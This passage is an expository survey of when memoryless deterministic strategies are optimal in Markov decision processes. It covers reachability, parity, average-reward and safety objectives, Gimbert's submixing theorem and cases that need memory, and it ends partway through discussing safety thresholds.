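# When memoryless deterministic strategies suffice in Markov decision processes with several objectives and safety constraints

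## Markov decision processes, strategies and what it means to suffice

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decisions with random outcomes. At each step, the process is in one of several states, and a decision-maker chooses one of the actions available there. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. Researchers have studied MDPs since the 1950s and use them in operations research, the verification of computer systems and reinforcement learning.

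A strategy (called a policy or scheduler in some papers) is the decision-maker's rule for picking actions. The simplest strategies, called memoryless deterministic, always choose the same action in a given state. For many single objectives no other strategy does better, but combinations of objectives often require memory, randomization or both. Stating exactly when memoryless deterministic strategies suffice requires some definitions, partly because "suffice" has several meanings that are not equivalent.

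### States, runs and probabilities

A finite MDP consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and, for each state s and each action a available in s, a probability distribution δ(s, a) over next states. Every state has at least one available action. A run is an infinite sequence of states and actions s₀ a₀ s₁ a₁ … in which every step has positive probability. A history is a finite prefix of a run that ends in a state.

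This section uses one small example throughout. A courier is at the Depot, at North or at South. At the Depot the courier has two actions, taking the south road or the north road. The south road always leads to South. The north road crosses a drawbridge that is open half the time, so this action leads to North or leaves the courier at the Depot, each with probability 1/2. At North the only action is to return to the Depot. At South the courier can return to the Depot or wait.

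In full generality a strategy σ is a function from histories to probability distributions over the available actions. A strategy and a start state together remove all choice and leave only chance. The probability of a history is then a product with two factors per step, one for the strategy's choice and one for the move that follows:

P(s₀ a₀ s₁ a₁ s₂ …) = σ(s₀)(a₀) · δ(s₀, a₀)(s₁) · σ(s₀ a₀ s₁)(a₁) · δ(s₁, a₁)(s₂) · …

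Suppose the courier flips a fair coin to choose a road at every departure. The history "north road, bridge closed, south road, South" then has probability 1/2 · 1/2 · 1/2 · 1 = 1/8. A single infinite run usually has probability zero, so we assign probabilities to sets of runs instead. The product for a history is the probability of the set of all runs that begin with it, and Carathéodory's extension theorem extends these probabilities uniquely to every set of runs considered below.

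### Classes of strategies

A memoryless deterministic (MD) strategy is a function from states to actions. The courier has four, because there are two roads to choose from at the Depot and two actions, returning or waiting, at South.

A memoryless randomised (MR) strategy fixes a distribution over actions for each state. For example, the courier can choose his road by tossing a fair coin at every departure. If he also returns from South each time, he visits both customers infinitely often with probability one. No MD strategy achieves this, because an MD strategy sends him down the same road every time.

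Memory can achieve the same result without a coin. A finite-memory strategy has finitely many memory modes, updates its mode as the run proceeds, and chooses actions based on the current mode and state. With two modes, "north next" and "south next", the courier can alternate between North and South by switching modes each time he reaches his current destination.

A mixed strategy is a deterministic strategy chosen at random at the start and followed throughout. For example, the courier tosses a coin once, on the first morning, and always takes the north road if it lands heads or the south road if it lands tails, so he visits only one customer in any run.

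General strategies may use the whole history. For example, the courier could number his decisions at the Depot and take the north road at decisions 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the south road at all the others. The gaps between attempts at the bridge grow without limit, so no deterministic machine with finitely many modes can implement this strategy.

Kuhn's theorem, a classical result of game theory, states that tossing a coin at every step and making one random draw at the start are equivalent in an MDP: for every strategy of either kind, there is one of the other kind that induces the same probabilities over runs. The theorem depends on unlimited memory, and Main and Randour (2022) proved in *Different Strokes in Randomised Strategies* that the equivalence fails without it. The courier's strategy of tossing a coin at every departure is a counterexample. It needs no memory, yet it generates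 infinitely many sequences of roads. A mixed strategy that reproduces it has to draw from uncountably many deterministic strategies (Main and Randour, 2025, *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*), and infinitely many of those need infinite memory.

A finite-memory machine can randomise its initial mode, its choice of action or its update from mode to mode. A theorem that "finite memory with randomisation suffices" is incomplete until it specifies which of these it allows, because the choice affects which strategies are available. Randomising only the initial mode is strictly weaker than randomising only the action. Randomising all three gives the largest class, and either the initial mode or the action, but not both, can be made deterministic without shrinking that class.

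### Why people want MD strategies

The number of MD strategies is the product, over all states, of the number of actions available there. For the courier that is 2 · 1 · 2 = 4. Twenty states with two actions each give 1,048,576 strategies, and a hundred states with three actions each give about 5 × 10⁴⁷, so trying them all is rarely feasible. Finiteness is still useful in proofs and algorithms. Strategy improvement, for example, starts from an arbitrary MD strategy and swaps in better actions round by round. The textbook *Games on Graphs* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023) shows that, for discounted reward, every change of strategy raises the value in some state and lowers it in none. The method therefore never repeats a strategy and, because there are finitely many, must stop.

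MD strategies are also easy to check. Fixing the action in each state turns the MDP into a Markov chain (an MDP without choices) on the same states. Solving systems of linear equations then gives the chain's reachability probabilities and expected rewards. Running the strategy takes a table with one row per state.

Whether such a table is simple in practice is debatable. *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that even a memoryless strategy can become unwieldy when the state space is large, that some memoryless strategies are much easier to explain or verify than others, and that the usual machine model exaggerates the complexity of strategies that a programmer would write with a counter. For example, "try the north road at every thousandth decision" needs about a thousand modes but only one line of code. The objection is a good one, but it concerns how to write strategies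 down, while the theorems in this subject are mostly about how many modes a strategy needs and whether it needs randomisation.

### Objectives and rewards

An objective is a set of runs, and a strategy is judged by the probability that it produces a run in that set. Alternatively, each step k of a run carries a reward rₖ, and a strategy is judged by the expected value of some summary of the rewards. Six cases come up repeatedly.

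| Name | Condition or quantity | For the courier |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The run never leaves a given set of safe states | Never enter South |
| Reachability | The run visits a target set at least once | Get to North once |
| Büchi | The run visits a target set infinitely often | Keep coming back to North |
| Parity | States carry numbers; the largest number seen infinitely often is even | With Depot 1, North 2, South 3: visit North for ever and South only finitely often |
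| Discounted reward | r₀ + λr₁ + λ²r₂ + …, for a fixed λ with 0 ≤ λ < 1 | Early deliveries count for more |
| Long-run average reward | The limit of (r₀ + … + rₙ₋₁)/n as n grows | Deliveries per step |

A safety objective requires a run never to reach an unsafe state, so it is the complement of a reachability objective. A Büchi objective is a parity objective with priorities 1 and 2. The running average of the rewards along a run may oscillate forever, in which case papers usually take its limit inferior.

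Suppose the courier earns a reward of 1 each time he arrives at a customer. If he always takes the north road, he needs two attempts on average to cross and one step to return, so his long-run average reward is 1/3. If he always takes the south road, the average is 1/2. With λ = 0.9, the discounted totals starting from the Depot are about 3.45 for the north road and 5.26 for the south road.

Changing a finite prefix of a run does not affect whether the run satisfies a Büchi or parity objective, nor does it affect the run's average reward. Dantam and Mayr (2026), in *Mean-Payoff-Parity and Lifting Strategies from MDPs to 2-Player Stochastic Games*, use the term shift-invariant for this property. Reachability is not shift-invariant, since a single early visit to the target is enough to satisfy it.

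### Where runs end up

Shift-invariant objectives depend only on what happens in the long run, which has a simple structure. An end component is a set of states and actions in which a run can stay forever and can get from any state to any other. The Depot and North, with the actions "north road" and "return", form an end component, because the courier just stays at the Depot if the bridge is closed. South with "wait" is another, and so is the whole map. The Depot alone is not an end component, because either road may take the courier away from it.

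Under any strategy, even one that uses unlimited memory and randomisation, the set of states that a run visits infinitely often is an end component with probability one. Bertrand and colleagues, who credit the notion of an end component to de Alfaro's thesis, prove this by contradiction. Suppose runs settle with positive probability in a set X in which no run can stay for sure. Then X contains a state where every available action has a positive probability of leaving X, and since the MDP is finite, that probability is at least some fixed p > 0. A run that settles in X returns to this state infinitely often and must stay in X each time. The probability of staying k times is at most (1 − p)ᵏ, which tends to zero as k grows.

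In a Markov chain, which has no choices, this reduces to the older fact that almost every run eventually enters a strongly connected set of states it cannot leave. Etessami's *Analysis of Probabilistic Processes and Automata Theory* takes this fact as background. In an MDP, a strategy can influence which end component a run settles in. There may be exponentially many end components, but the maximal ones, which no larger end component contains, are disjoint. There are therefore at most as many maximal end components as states, and a polynomial-time algorithm finds them.

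### Sure, almost sure, and likely enough

An objective can be required to hold surely (on every run), almost surely (with probability one), or with probability at least a given threshold. The drawbridge on the north road is open with probability 1/2 at each attempt, independently of the other attempts. If the courier keeps trying until he gets across, he succeeds within n attempts with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. This tends to 1, so he reaches North almost surely. He does not reach it surely, because the run on which the bridge is closed every time is possible, although it has probability zero. If he instead gives up after three failed attempts and goes south for good, he reaches North with probability 7/8, which meets a threshold of 0.8 but not one of 0.9.

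Only the threshold constraint depends on the exact probabilities. If the bridge is open one time in a hundred, the patient courier still crosses almost surely but not surely, while the one who stops after three attempts crosses with probability about 0.03. Berthon, Katoen and Winkler (2024) note in *Markov Decision Processes with Sure Parity and Multiple Reachability Objectives* that, for sure requirements, chance can be replaced by an adversary who always picks the worst outcome. Their example is a live television game show in which a contestant may roll a die repeatedly. The broadcaster needs more than a game that ends with probability one, so the number of rolls must have a limit fixed in advance.

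For safety, sure and almost-sure satisfaction are equivalent. A run that leaves the safe set does so after finitely many steps, and every finite history that is possible under a strategy has positive probability. So if the probability of leaving is zero, no possible run leaves.

### What "suffice" can mean

A class of strategies suffices for a requirement if, whenever some strategy meets the requirement, one in the class does. The value of a state is the supremum, over all strategies, of the probability or expected reward from that state. A strategy is optimal if it attains the value and ε-optimal if it comes within ε of it. Depending on the paper, the requirement may be an optimal strategy, an ε-optimal strategy for every ε > 0, or only a strategy whose probability or expected reward reaches a given number.

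These questions can have different answers in the same MDP. Suppose the courier's payoff is his long-run average number of arrivals per step on runs that visit North infinitely often, and 0 on all other runs. He can make at most one arrival every two steps, so no strategy achieves more than 1/2. The best MD strategy always takes the north road and achieves 1/3. An MR strategy that takes the north road with probability 1/10, and otherwise goes south and returns, achieves about 0.487; with probability 1/100 it achieves about 0.499. No MR or finite-memory strategy achieves exactly 1/2, because visiting North infinitely often with such a strategy means spending a positive fraction of steps at the closed bridge. The strategy that tries the north road at decisions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and returns from every delivery, achieves 1/2. Its attempts become so rare that the failures do not affect the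 long-run average, but it makes infinitely many attempts, and almost surely infinitely many succeed.

So MD strategies suffice for a threshold of 0.3. For 0.49 they do not, but MR strategies do, and for 0.5 the courier needs infinite memory. MR strategies therefore suffice for coming within any ε > 0 of the optimum, but not for attaining it.

That last gap cannot occur for MD strategies. There are only finitely many of them, so if for every ε > 0 some MD strategy comes within ε of the value, the best MD strategy attains the value. An optimal MD strategy meets every threshold on that objective that any strategy can meet from the same start state.

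A strategy may be optimal from only one start state, or it may be uniformly optimal, meaning optimal from every state. Suppose the courier must visit both customers at least once. If he starts at North, the MD strategy that takes the south road at the Depot achieves this. If he starts at South, returning to the Depot and always taking the north road there achieves it almost surely. These strategies take different roads at the Depot, so no single MD strategy works from both North and South. If he starts at the Depot, no MD strategy works.

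## Single objectives that need neither memory nor randomisation

For most standard objectives, taken one at a time, every finite MDP has an optimal MD strategy. For each objective below, there is a single MD strategy that is optimal from every start state.

- Discounted reward: Shapley (1953), who worked with two-player games, and Blackwell (1962).
- Reachability and safety: Howard (1960) and Blackwell (1962).
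- Long-run average reward: Howard (1960), Blackwell (1962) and Derman (1962).
- Parity: Courcoubetis and Yannakakis (1990).
- Limsup reward, the largest reward that a run collects infinitely often, and liminf reward, the smallest: Maitra and Sudderth (1996).

These attributions come from *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues, 2019) and *Two-Player Perfect-Information Shift-Invariant Submixing Stochastic Games Are Half-Positional* (Gimbert and Kelmendi, 2014). The proof is simplest for discounted reward, and reachability shows what can go wrong without a discount.

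### Discounted reward and the Bellman equation

Write r(s, a) for the expected reward of taking action a in state s. The Bellman equation requires, for every state s,

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + λ · Σₜ δ(s, a)(t) · V(t) ].

Applying the right-hand side to a guess at V gives a new guess. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, the new guesses differ by at most λd, because averaging over next states cannot increase the difference and multiplying by λ reduces it. Repeating this therefore makes all guesses converge to the same limit, which is the only V that satisfies the equation.

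No strategy earns more than V. Whatever action a strategy picks in state s, with whatever memory or randomization, the bracket is at most V(s). Applying this n times gives

E[r₀ + λr₁ + … + λⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁] + λⁿ · E[V(sₙ)] ≤ V(s₀).

V is bounded, so the second term tends to zero as n grows, and the total discounted reward is at most V(s₀). If an MD strategy picks, in each state s, any action for which the bracket equals V(s), every inequality becomes an equality, and its total discounted reward is exactly V(s₀) from every start state s₀.

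For the courier with λ = 0.9, the solution is V(Depot) ≈ 5.26 and V(North) = V(South) ≈ 4.74. At the Depot, the south road gives 1 + 0.9 · 4.74 ≈ 5.26, while the north road gives only 5.00. At South, returning gives 4.74 and waiting gives 4.26. The optimal MD strategy is therefore to take the south road and return.

Blackwell showed that a single MD strategy is optimal for discounted reward at every discount factor λ close enough to 1. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues note that every such strategy also maximises the long-run average reward.

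### Reachability and the danger of looping

Let v(s) be the highest probability of reaching the target from s. It equals 1 on the target, and elsewhere

v(s) = maxₐ Σₜ δ(s, a)(t) · v(t).

Without λ the argument above fails, because the equation can have several solutions (v = 1 everywhere is always one) and a maximising action can be useless.

Suppose the courier wants to reach North. He can do so almost surely from all three states, so v = 1 in each. At the Depot both roads are maximising actions, since he can still come back from South and try the bridge. But if he always takes the south road and then returns, he picks a maximising action at every step and never reaches North.

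We can fix this by choosing maximising actions that make progress towards the target. The construction starts with X equal to the target set. As long as some state outside X has a maximising action that enters X with positive probability, the construction fixes that action for that state and adds the state to X. In the courier example, it adds the Depot first, with the north road, and then South, with "return", so the resulting strategy never takes the south road.

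This procedure covers every state with v > 0. Suppose it left some out, and let m be the highest value among them. In a left-out state of value m, a maximising action never enters X, and the average value of the next state is m, so every possible next state is also a left-out state of value m. A strategy that uses only maximising actions from there therefore never reaches the target. Once a strategy uses any other action, its chance of reaching the target is at most m − η, where η > 0 is the smallest loss from such an action. So no strategy has a chance above m − η, which contradicts the definition of v.

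The resulting MD strategy is optimal. Let p be the smallest positive transition probability and n the number of states. From any state with v > 0, the run reaches the target within n steps with probability at least pⁿ, so it almost surely reaches either the target or a state where v = 0. Maximising actions keep the expected value of v constant from step to step. The probability of reaching the target from s is therefore v(s).

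Safety objectives need no such repair, because cycling among safe states does no harm. Let v(s) now be the highest probability of staying safe for ever from s, and make the unsafe states absorbing. Under maximising actions, the expected value of v again stays constant. Since v is at most 1 in safe states and 0 in unsafe ones, the run is still safe after n steps with probability at least v(s), for every n.

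The result for reachability also follows from the theorem on average reward. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues suggest making the target absorbing and giving a reward of 1 per step there and 0 elsewhere. A run then has average reward 1 if it reaches the target and 0 otherwise, so the expected average is the probability of reaching the target.

### Gimbert's theorem

The original proofs for the other objectives have little in common. For average reward, Derman reduced the problem to the discounted case, while Bierth (1987) used martingales and linear algebra. Gillette's 1957 proof for two-player games contained an error that Liggett and Lippman corrected in 1969. In *Pure stationary optimal strategies in Markov decision processes*, Gimbert (2007) looked for a common reason why these objectives need neither memory nor randomisation, and found two properties that together are sufficient.

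Let f be a payoff, a bounded and measurable function from infinite sequences of labels (such as rewards or parity numbers) to real numbers. It must ignore finite prefixes, the property called shift-invariance above. And it must be submixing, which means that for all finite non-empty sequences u₀, v₀, u₁, v₁, …

f(u₀v₀u₁v₁…) ≤ max{ f(u₀u₁u₂…), f(v₀v₁v₂…) }.

In words, interleaving two runs never yields a higher payoff than the better of the two. Gimbert proved that for every such payoff, every finite MDP has an MD strategy that is optimal from all states.

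A strategy that sometimes takes one action in a state and sometimes another produces an interleaving of two simpler runs. If interleaving never helps, the strategy can use just one of the actions in that state and do no worse.

The proof is by induction on the number of spare actions in the MDP M, Σₛ (|A(s)| − 1), where A(s) is the set of actions available in s. With no spare actions there is only one strategy, and it is MD. Otherwise, some state s has at least two actions, and we split A(s) into two non-empty groups, A₀ and A₁. Let M₀ be the MDP that keeps only the actions A₀ at s, and M₁ the one that keeps only A₁. Both have fewer spare actions than M, so by induction they have optimal MD strategies σ₀ and σ₁. Let v₀ and v₁ be the values of s in M₀ and M₁. The main step is to prove that the value of s in M is max{v₀, v₁}.

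It is at least that much, because every strategy in M₀ or M₁ is also a strategy in M. For the other direction, we take any strategy in M, start it at s, and cut the run at each visit to s, so that every piece begins with an action from A₀ or A₁.

Some runs visit s only finitely often. At the last visit, such a run takes some action a and then never returns to s. Since f ignores finite prefixes, the part of the run from that visit onwards determines the payoff. To bound this payoff, Gimbert uses a forgetful strategy, which starts with a, continues as the original strategy would, and starts afresh with a whenever it returns to s. If each attempt has probability e > 0 of never returning, the probability of at least k returns is (1 − e)ᵏ, so almost surely some attempt never returns. The expected payoff of the forgetful strategy is therefore the average payoff of the runs that start with a and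 do not return. Since the forgetful strategy uses only one action at s, it is a strategy in M₀ or M₁, and its expected payoff is at most max{v₀, v₁}.

Other runs visit s infinitely often. Cut such a run into pieces at its visits to s. Joining the pieces that begin with an action from A₀ gives a run of M₀, and joining the rest gives a run of M₁. If one of these is finite, the original run agrees with the other from some point on. If both are infinite, the original run interleaves them, and submixing bounds its payoff by the larger of their payoffs. The proof needs submixing only in this last case.

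It remains to bound the payoff of the joined-up runs. The interruptions do not change any transition probabilities, so the joined-up pieces from A₀ behave like a run of M₀ under some strategy. Gimbert and Kelmendi give a short proof that a run of M₀ almost surely has payoff at most v₀ if it visits s infinitely often. By Lévy's zero-one law, the expected payoff given the history so far converges almost surely to the actual payoff. At each visit to s this expectation is at most v₀, because the payoff does not depend on what happened before the visit. A sequence that is at most v₀ infinitely often cannot converge to anything larger. The same holds for M₁ and v₁, so the value of s in M is max{v₀, v₁}.

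Suppose v₀ ≥ v₁. Then σ₀ is optimal in M from every state t. Changing any strategy from t so that it switches to σ₀ when it first reaches s cannot lower its payoff, since no strategy has a payoff above v₀ from s. The changed strategy never uses an action from A₁ at s, so it is a strategy in M₀, where σ₀ does at least as well, and this completes the induction.

### Which payoffs pass the test

An objective has payoff 1 on winning runs and 0 on losing ones, so it is submixing if interleaving two losing runs never produces a winning run. Parity objectives are submixing. In a losing run, the largest number seen infinitely often is odd. When two losing runs are interleaved, the largest number seen infinitely often is the larger of their two odd numbers, so the interleaving also loses.

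The limsup reward of an interleaving is the larger of the two limsup rewards, and its liminf reward is the smaller of the two liminf rewards. The running average of an interleaving is a weighted mean of the running averages of its two parts, so it is at most the larger of the two, and the same bound holds for their limits superior.

Discounted reward and reachability depend on finite prefixes, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. Making the target absorbing turns reachability into a Büchi objective. For discounted reward, Gimbert and Kelmendi follow Shapley in treating the discount as a probability of stopping at each step, which reduces the problem to average reward.

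The theorem also applies to any increasing function of a payoff that ignores prefixes and is submixing, because the function preserves both properties. MD strategies therefore maximise the probability that the long-run average reaches a given bound, which is a different goal from maximising the expected average. For example, a guaranteed average of 1 has a higher probability of being positive than an even chance of 0 or 3, but a lower expectation.

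Gimbert gives two more constructions. One is a weighted sum of such a payoff and the liminf reward, for a controller who wants high peaks without very low rewards in between. The other gives priority to minimising the frequency of errors, then maximises the peak reward on runs with only finitely many errors. Each construction combines two criteria into a single objective for which some MD strategy is optimal.

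### Sufficient but not necessary

The long-run average defined with the limit inferior is not submixing, although MD strategies are optimal for it. A counterexample uses two runs whose rewards are divided into blocks of length 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The first run has reward 0 throughout the first block, 1 throughout the second, and keeps alternating. The second run has 1 wherever the first has 0, and 0 wherever it has 1. Each running average falls close to 1/11 at the end of every long block of zeros, so each run has liminf average 1/11. If the runs are interleaved one reward at a time, every pair contains one 0 and one 1, so the average is 1/2, which is higher than that of either run.

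Memoryless deterministic (MD) strategies also suffice for maximising the expected liminf average. An MD strategy that is optimal for the limsup average produces a finite Markov chain in which the running averages converge almost surely, so its expected liminf and limsup averages are equal. No strategy can have a higher expected liminf average, because the liminf of a run is never above its limsup. Gimbert and Zielonka (2016), in *Optimal deterministic stationary strategies in perfect-information stochastic games with global preferences*, use the same convergence to handle a player who minimises the average.

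In 2010, Zielonka found a necessary and sufficient condition, stated in terms of optimal strategies in multi-armed bandit games. According to Gimbert and Kelmendi, it is much harder to check than submixing, which can be checked by examining only the payoff.

### Visiting A and B infinitely often

An objective that fails the submixing test may therefore still admit optimal MD strategies, although some that fail it, such as "visit A and B infinitely often", do not.

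Let A and B be the customers North and South. One run repeats Depot, North forever, and another repeats Depot, South forever. Both lose because each misses a customer. Interleaving them gives a run that repeats Depot, North, Depot, South forever, which wins because it visits both customers.

The courier wins with probability 0 under every MD strategy, but wins almost surely by tossing a coin at every departure or by using the two-mode alternation described earlier. Therefore, no MD strategy is ε-optimal for any ε < 1.

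If he chooses by tossing a fair coin, the probability that the next k tosses all send him south is 2⁻ᵏ. This tends to 0 as k grows, so he almost surely takes the north road infinitely often, and by the same argument the south road too. A biased coin also works, as long as each road keeps a fixed positive probability.

Alternation can give a stronger guarantee than the coin. If an ordinary road replaced the drawbridge, alternation would take the courier to each customer every four steps on every possible run, so he would win surely. With the coin he would win only almost surely, because a run in which every toss sends him south is possible.

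Randomisation can replace memory far beyond this example. A Muller objective is a list of sets of states, and a run wins if the set of states it visits infinitely often is on the list. Büchi, parity and "A and B infinitely often" are all special cases. Chatterjee, De Alfaro and Henzinger proved in *Trading memory for randomness* (2004) that MR strategies are optimal in MDPs for all Muller objectives.

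This is because almost every run settles in an end component, so almost every winning run settles in one whose set of states is on the list. Let E₁, E₂, …, Eₖ be these winning end components, in any order. Outside them, we follow an MD strategy that maximises the probability of reaching one of them. A state inside them may belong to several, so we use the lowest-numbered Eᵢ that contains it and choose with equal probability among the actions that keep the run in Eᵢ.

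The next state is then also in Eᵢ, so its lowest number is i or less. Since the number never rises, it eventually stops changing. From then on the strategy chooses randomly within one end component, so the run almost surely visits all of that component's states infinitely often and wins. The strategy's probability of winning therefore equals its probability of reaching a winning end component, and no strategy can do better.

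### Single objectives that do need memory

Randomization does not always make up for missing memory. Gimbert and Zielonka give an example they learned from Florian Horn. In one state the controller can idle, which yields 0, or try, which yields 1 or 2 with equal probability. After either action the process returns to the same state. A run wins if it contains a 1 and no 2.

The best strategy tries exactly once and, if the result is 1, idles for ever. It wins with probability 1/2 and needs one bit of memory. Every memoryless strategy wins with probability 0. If it never tries, it never gets a 1, and if it tries with any positive probability, it tries infinitely often and almost surely gets a 2.

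The objective is a variant of parity in which the largest number seen at any time, rather than infinitely often, must be odd. MD strategies suffice for it in MDPs without chance, so the example refutes a conjecture in Gimbert's paper that any payoff with optimal MD strategies in all MDPs without chance also has them in all MDPs.

Deadlines also require memory. Suppose the process must reach the target within T steps. Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen (2012), in *Strategy complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision processes and simple stochastic games*, use a small example with a single decision. From the start state, the process moves at each step to a state x with probability 1/2 and otherwise stays there. At x the controller chooses between a slow route, which always reaches the target in three steps, and a shortcut, which takes two steps and ends in the target or in a dead end with probability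 1/2 each.

Let T = 4. If the process reaches x after one step, three steps remain and the slow route is the better choice. If it reaches x after two steps, only the shortcut can still succeed. Choosing the route by the number of steps left succeeds with probability 1/2 + 1/4 · 1/2 = 5/8. Always taking the slow route succeeds with probability 1/2, and always taking the shortcut with probability 3/8. Tossing a coin at x succeeds with a probability between 3/8 and 1/2, so randomisation does not help here.

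The general method is backward induction. Let v₀(s) be 1 on the target and 0 elsewhere, and let vₖ(s) be the best probability of reaching the target with k steps left. On the target vₖ(s) = 1, and elsewhere

vₖ₊₁(s) = maxₐ Σₜ δ(s, a)(t) · vₖ(t).

The optimal action depends only on the state and the number of steps left, so a deterministic strategy with a step counter is optimal. The counter takes about log₂ T bits.

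If an ε-optimal strategy is enough, the counter can be smaller for a very long deadline. Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen consider MDPs with n states in which every random move is a fair choice between two successors. Once the deadline T exceeds about 2 · 2ⁿ · log₂(1/ε), it lowers the optimal value by at most ε, and an MD strategy that is optimal without a deadline is ε-optimal. For shorter deadlines, the controller counts steps, so log₂ log₂(1/ε) + n + 1 bits of memory are enough for any deadline. With 20 states and ε = 0.01, that is about 24 bits, or roughly 14 million memory modes.

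This bound is the best possible up to a constant factor. The example with the shortcut accounts for the log log term. For the term n, Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen replace the slow route with one that succeeds only after i tails in a row. Getting i tails in a row takes a number of tosses exponential in i, and the controller must count that far to know when to switch to the shortcut. In some MDPs, the action chosen by an exactly optimal strategy also keeps changing periodically as the number of remaining steps grows, with a period of at least 2^(c√(n log n)) for a constant c > 0.

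A decision-maker may know that the deadline is far off without knowing when it is. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues therefore say that one strategy overtakes another if, for every deadline from some T on, it has the higher probability of having reached the target. Some pairs of strategies are not comparable. Suppose three actions reach the target with probability 0, 1/2 and 7/8, and failure leaves the state unchanged. One strategy always uses the action with probability 1/2, and another cycles through the actions with probabilities 0, 7/8, 0. Over each three-step cycle, both strategies reduce the probability of not having reached the target by a factor of 8, so they are equal at the end of every cycle. But the first strategy is more likely to have reached the target after the first step of a cycle, and less likely after the second.

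In some MDPs, every strategy is overtaken by another. But if the transition probabilities are generic (for example, drawn at random from a continuous distribution), there is almost surely an MD strategy that overtakes every other memoryless strategy.

Under a limit on accumulated cost, the best choice can depend on how much has already been spent, just as under a deadline it can depend on how many steps have been taken. Suppose a traveller has a budget of 4 and first pays a toll that is 0 or 2 with equal probability. He then chooses between a train, which costs 3 and always arrives, and a bus, which costs 1 and arrives half the time. He should take the train if the toll was 0 and the bus if it was 2, because he can then no longer afford the train. This strategy gets him there within budget with probability 3/4, while always taking the train or always taking the bus does so with probability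 1/2.

If costs are non-negative integers and the budget is B, the controller only needs to remember how much it has spent, from 0 to B, or that it is over budget. These B + 2 memory modes suffice without randomisation, because the controller can use an MD strategy on pairs of a state and a memory mode. The number of pairs grows with B, so it can be exponential in the number of digits of B.

Another kind of objective concerns the probability distribution over states at each step, rather than individual runs. *Entropy Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives an example in which an MR strategy meets a low-entropy requirement but no MD strategy does. In general, even MR strategies are not enough for such objectives, and a strategy that tracks the current step can do better.

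### Two-player games and infinite MDPs

In a two-player stochastic game, an opponent with the opposite aim controls some of the states. Gimbert and Zielonka proved that if a payoff has optimal MD strategies in all MDPs, both for maximising and for minimising it, then both players have optimal MD strategies in all finite two-player games with that payoff. The results for parity and average reward games thus follow from those for MDPs. Both halves of the condition are necessary. Gimbert and Kelmendi describe a payoff that is 0 if the labels eventually follow the pattern a, bb, a, bbbb, a, bbbbbb and so on, and 1 otherwise. In an MDP, any MD strategy is optimal for the maximiser, because a finite Markov chain almost surely does not produce this pattern. But in a game, an opponent with memory can complete the pattern against any MD strategy, so the maximiser needs memory or randomisation to prevent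 it. If the payoff ignores prefixes and is submixing, the maximiser has an optimal MD strategy in every game, even if the minimiser does not. Gimbert and Zielonka's result does not extend to MR strategies. Dantam and Mayr constructed a shift-invariant objective for which both players have optimal MR strategies in all MDPs, but the maximiser needs infinite memory in a two-player game with two states and no random transitions.

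In countably infinite MDPs there may be no optimal strategy, even for reachability. For example, suppose the states include a ladder with rungs 1, 2, 3 and so on. On rung i the controller can climb to the next rung or jump, and a jump reaches the target with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁱ and a dead end otherwise. Jumping from a high enough rung reaches the target with probability as close to 1 as desired, but climbing for ever never reaches it, so no strategy attains the value 1. The proofs for finite MDPs fail here because there are infinitely many MD strategies and a run can keep moving to new states without settling in an end component. For parity objectives, Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2020), in *Strategy Complexity of Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs*, found that optimal strategies may need infinite memory even when they exist. An MD strategy may suffice, or the controller may need a step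 counter, or a step counter and one more bit, depending on the parity numbers in use, whether each state has finitely many successors, and whether the aim is an optimal or an ε-optimal strategy. More parity objectives admit MD strategies when every state has finitely many successors, according to *Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2017).

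## What a safety set with a probability threshold means

The requirement "stay safe with probability at least 0.9" has at least three readings. An optimal MD strategy for a safety objective meets every probability threshold that any strategy can meet, but this result covers only one of those readings. Let G be the set of safe states and p the threshold, and suppose the run starts in G.

| Reading | Requirement |
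|---|---|
| Whole run | With probability at least p, the run never leaves G |
| Every moment | At each step t, the state is in G with probability at least p |
| Every visited state | Each time the run is in a safe state, the probability of staying in G from then on is at least p |

A machine that needs no decisions separates the whole-run reading from the every-moment reading. While the machine works, it breaks down at each step with probability 0.1, and one step after a breakdown it is working again. It gets through n steps without a breakdown with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is about 0.35 for n = 10 and tends to 0 as n grows. The whole-run probability is therefore 0. Now let xₜ be the probability that the machine is working at step t. Then

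xₜ₊₁ = 0.9 · xₜ + 1 · (1 − xₜ) = 1 − 0.1 · xₜ,

which gives 1, 0.9, 0.91, 0.909 and so on, with limit 10/11. Since xₜ is at most 1, no term falls below 0.9. The machine meets the threshold 0.9 at every moment, but over the whole run it meets no positive threshold at all.

Another machine becomes either unbreakable or faulty at its first step, with probability 1/2 each. A faulty machine works for one more step and then fails, so the probability of staying safe for the whole run is 1/2. But while a faulty machine still works, it is in a safe state with no chance of staying safe, so the requirement on visited states fails for every p > 0.

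The requirement on visited states implies the one on the whole run, because the start state is a visited safe state. The whole-run requirement implies the every-moment one, because a run that never leaves G is in G at each step. For p = 1, all three requirements are equivalent. If the probability of being outside G is zero at each step, the probability of ever being outside G is at most a sum of countably many zeros, so it is also zero. After any history that can occur, the probability of leaving G later is therefore zero as well.

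For smaller p, the right reading depends on the application. The whole-run reading suits a single machine that must survive. The every-moment reading suits a population, such as 10,000 independent copies of the first machine, of which about 9,000 or more are working at any time. *MDPs as Distribution Transformers* (Akshay, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2023) gives another example, a chemical reaction in which the concentration of one compound must never exceed 10%. The requirement on visited states suits an operator who has to justify continuing, whatever has happened so far.

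### The whole run

Let v(s) be the highest probability of never leaving G from s. The best a strategy can do from a safe state is to choose the best first action and then continue as well as possible, so v solves

w(s) = 0 for s outside G,

w(s) = maxₐ Σₜ δ(s, a)(t) · w(t) for s in G,

with all values between 0 and 1. There can be other solutions, and w = 0 everywhere is always one. Suppose a hiker on a river bank can wait or cross. Crossing takes him to permanent safety with probability 0.8, and otherwise he drowns. If w = 1 on the far side, the equation for the bank is w(bank) = max{w(bank), 0.8}, and every number from 0.8 to 1 solves it. The correct value is 1, because he can wait for ever.

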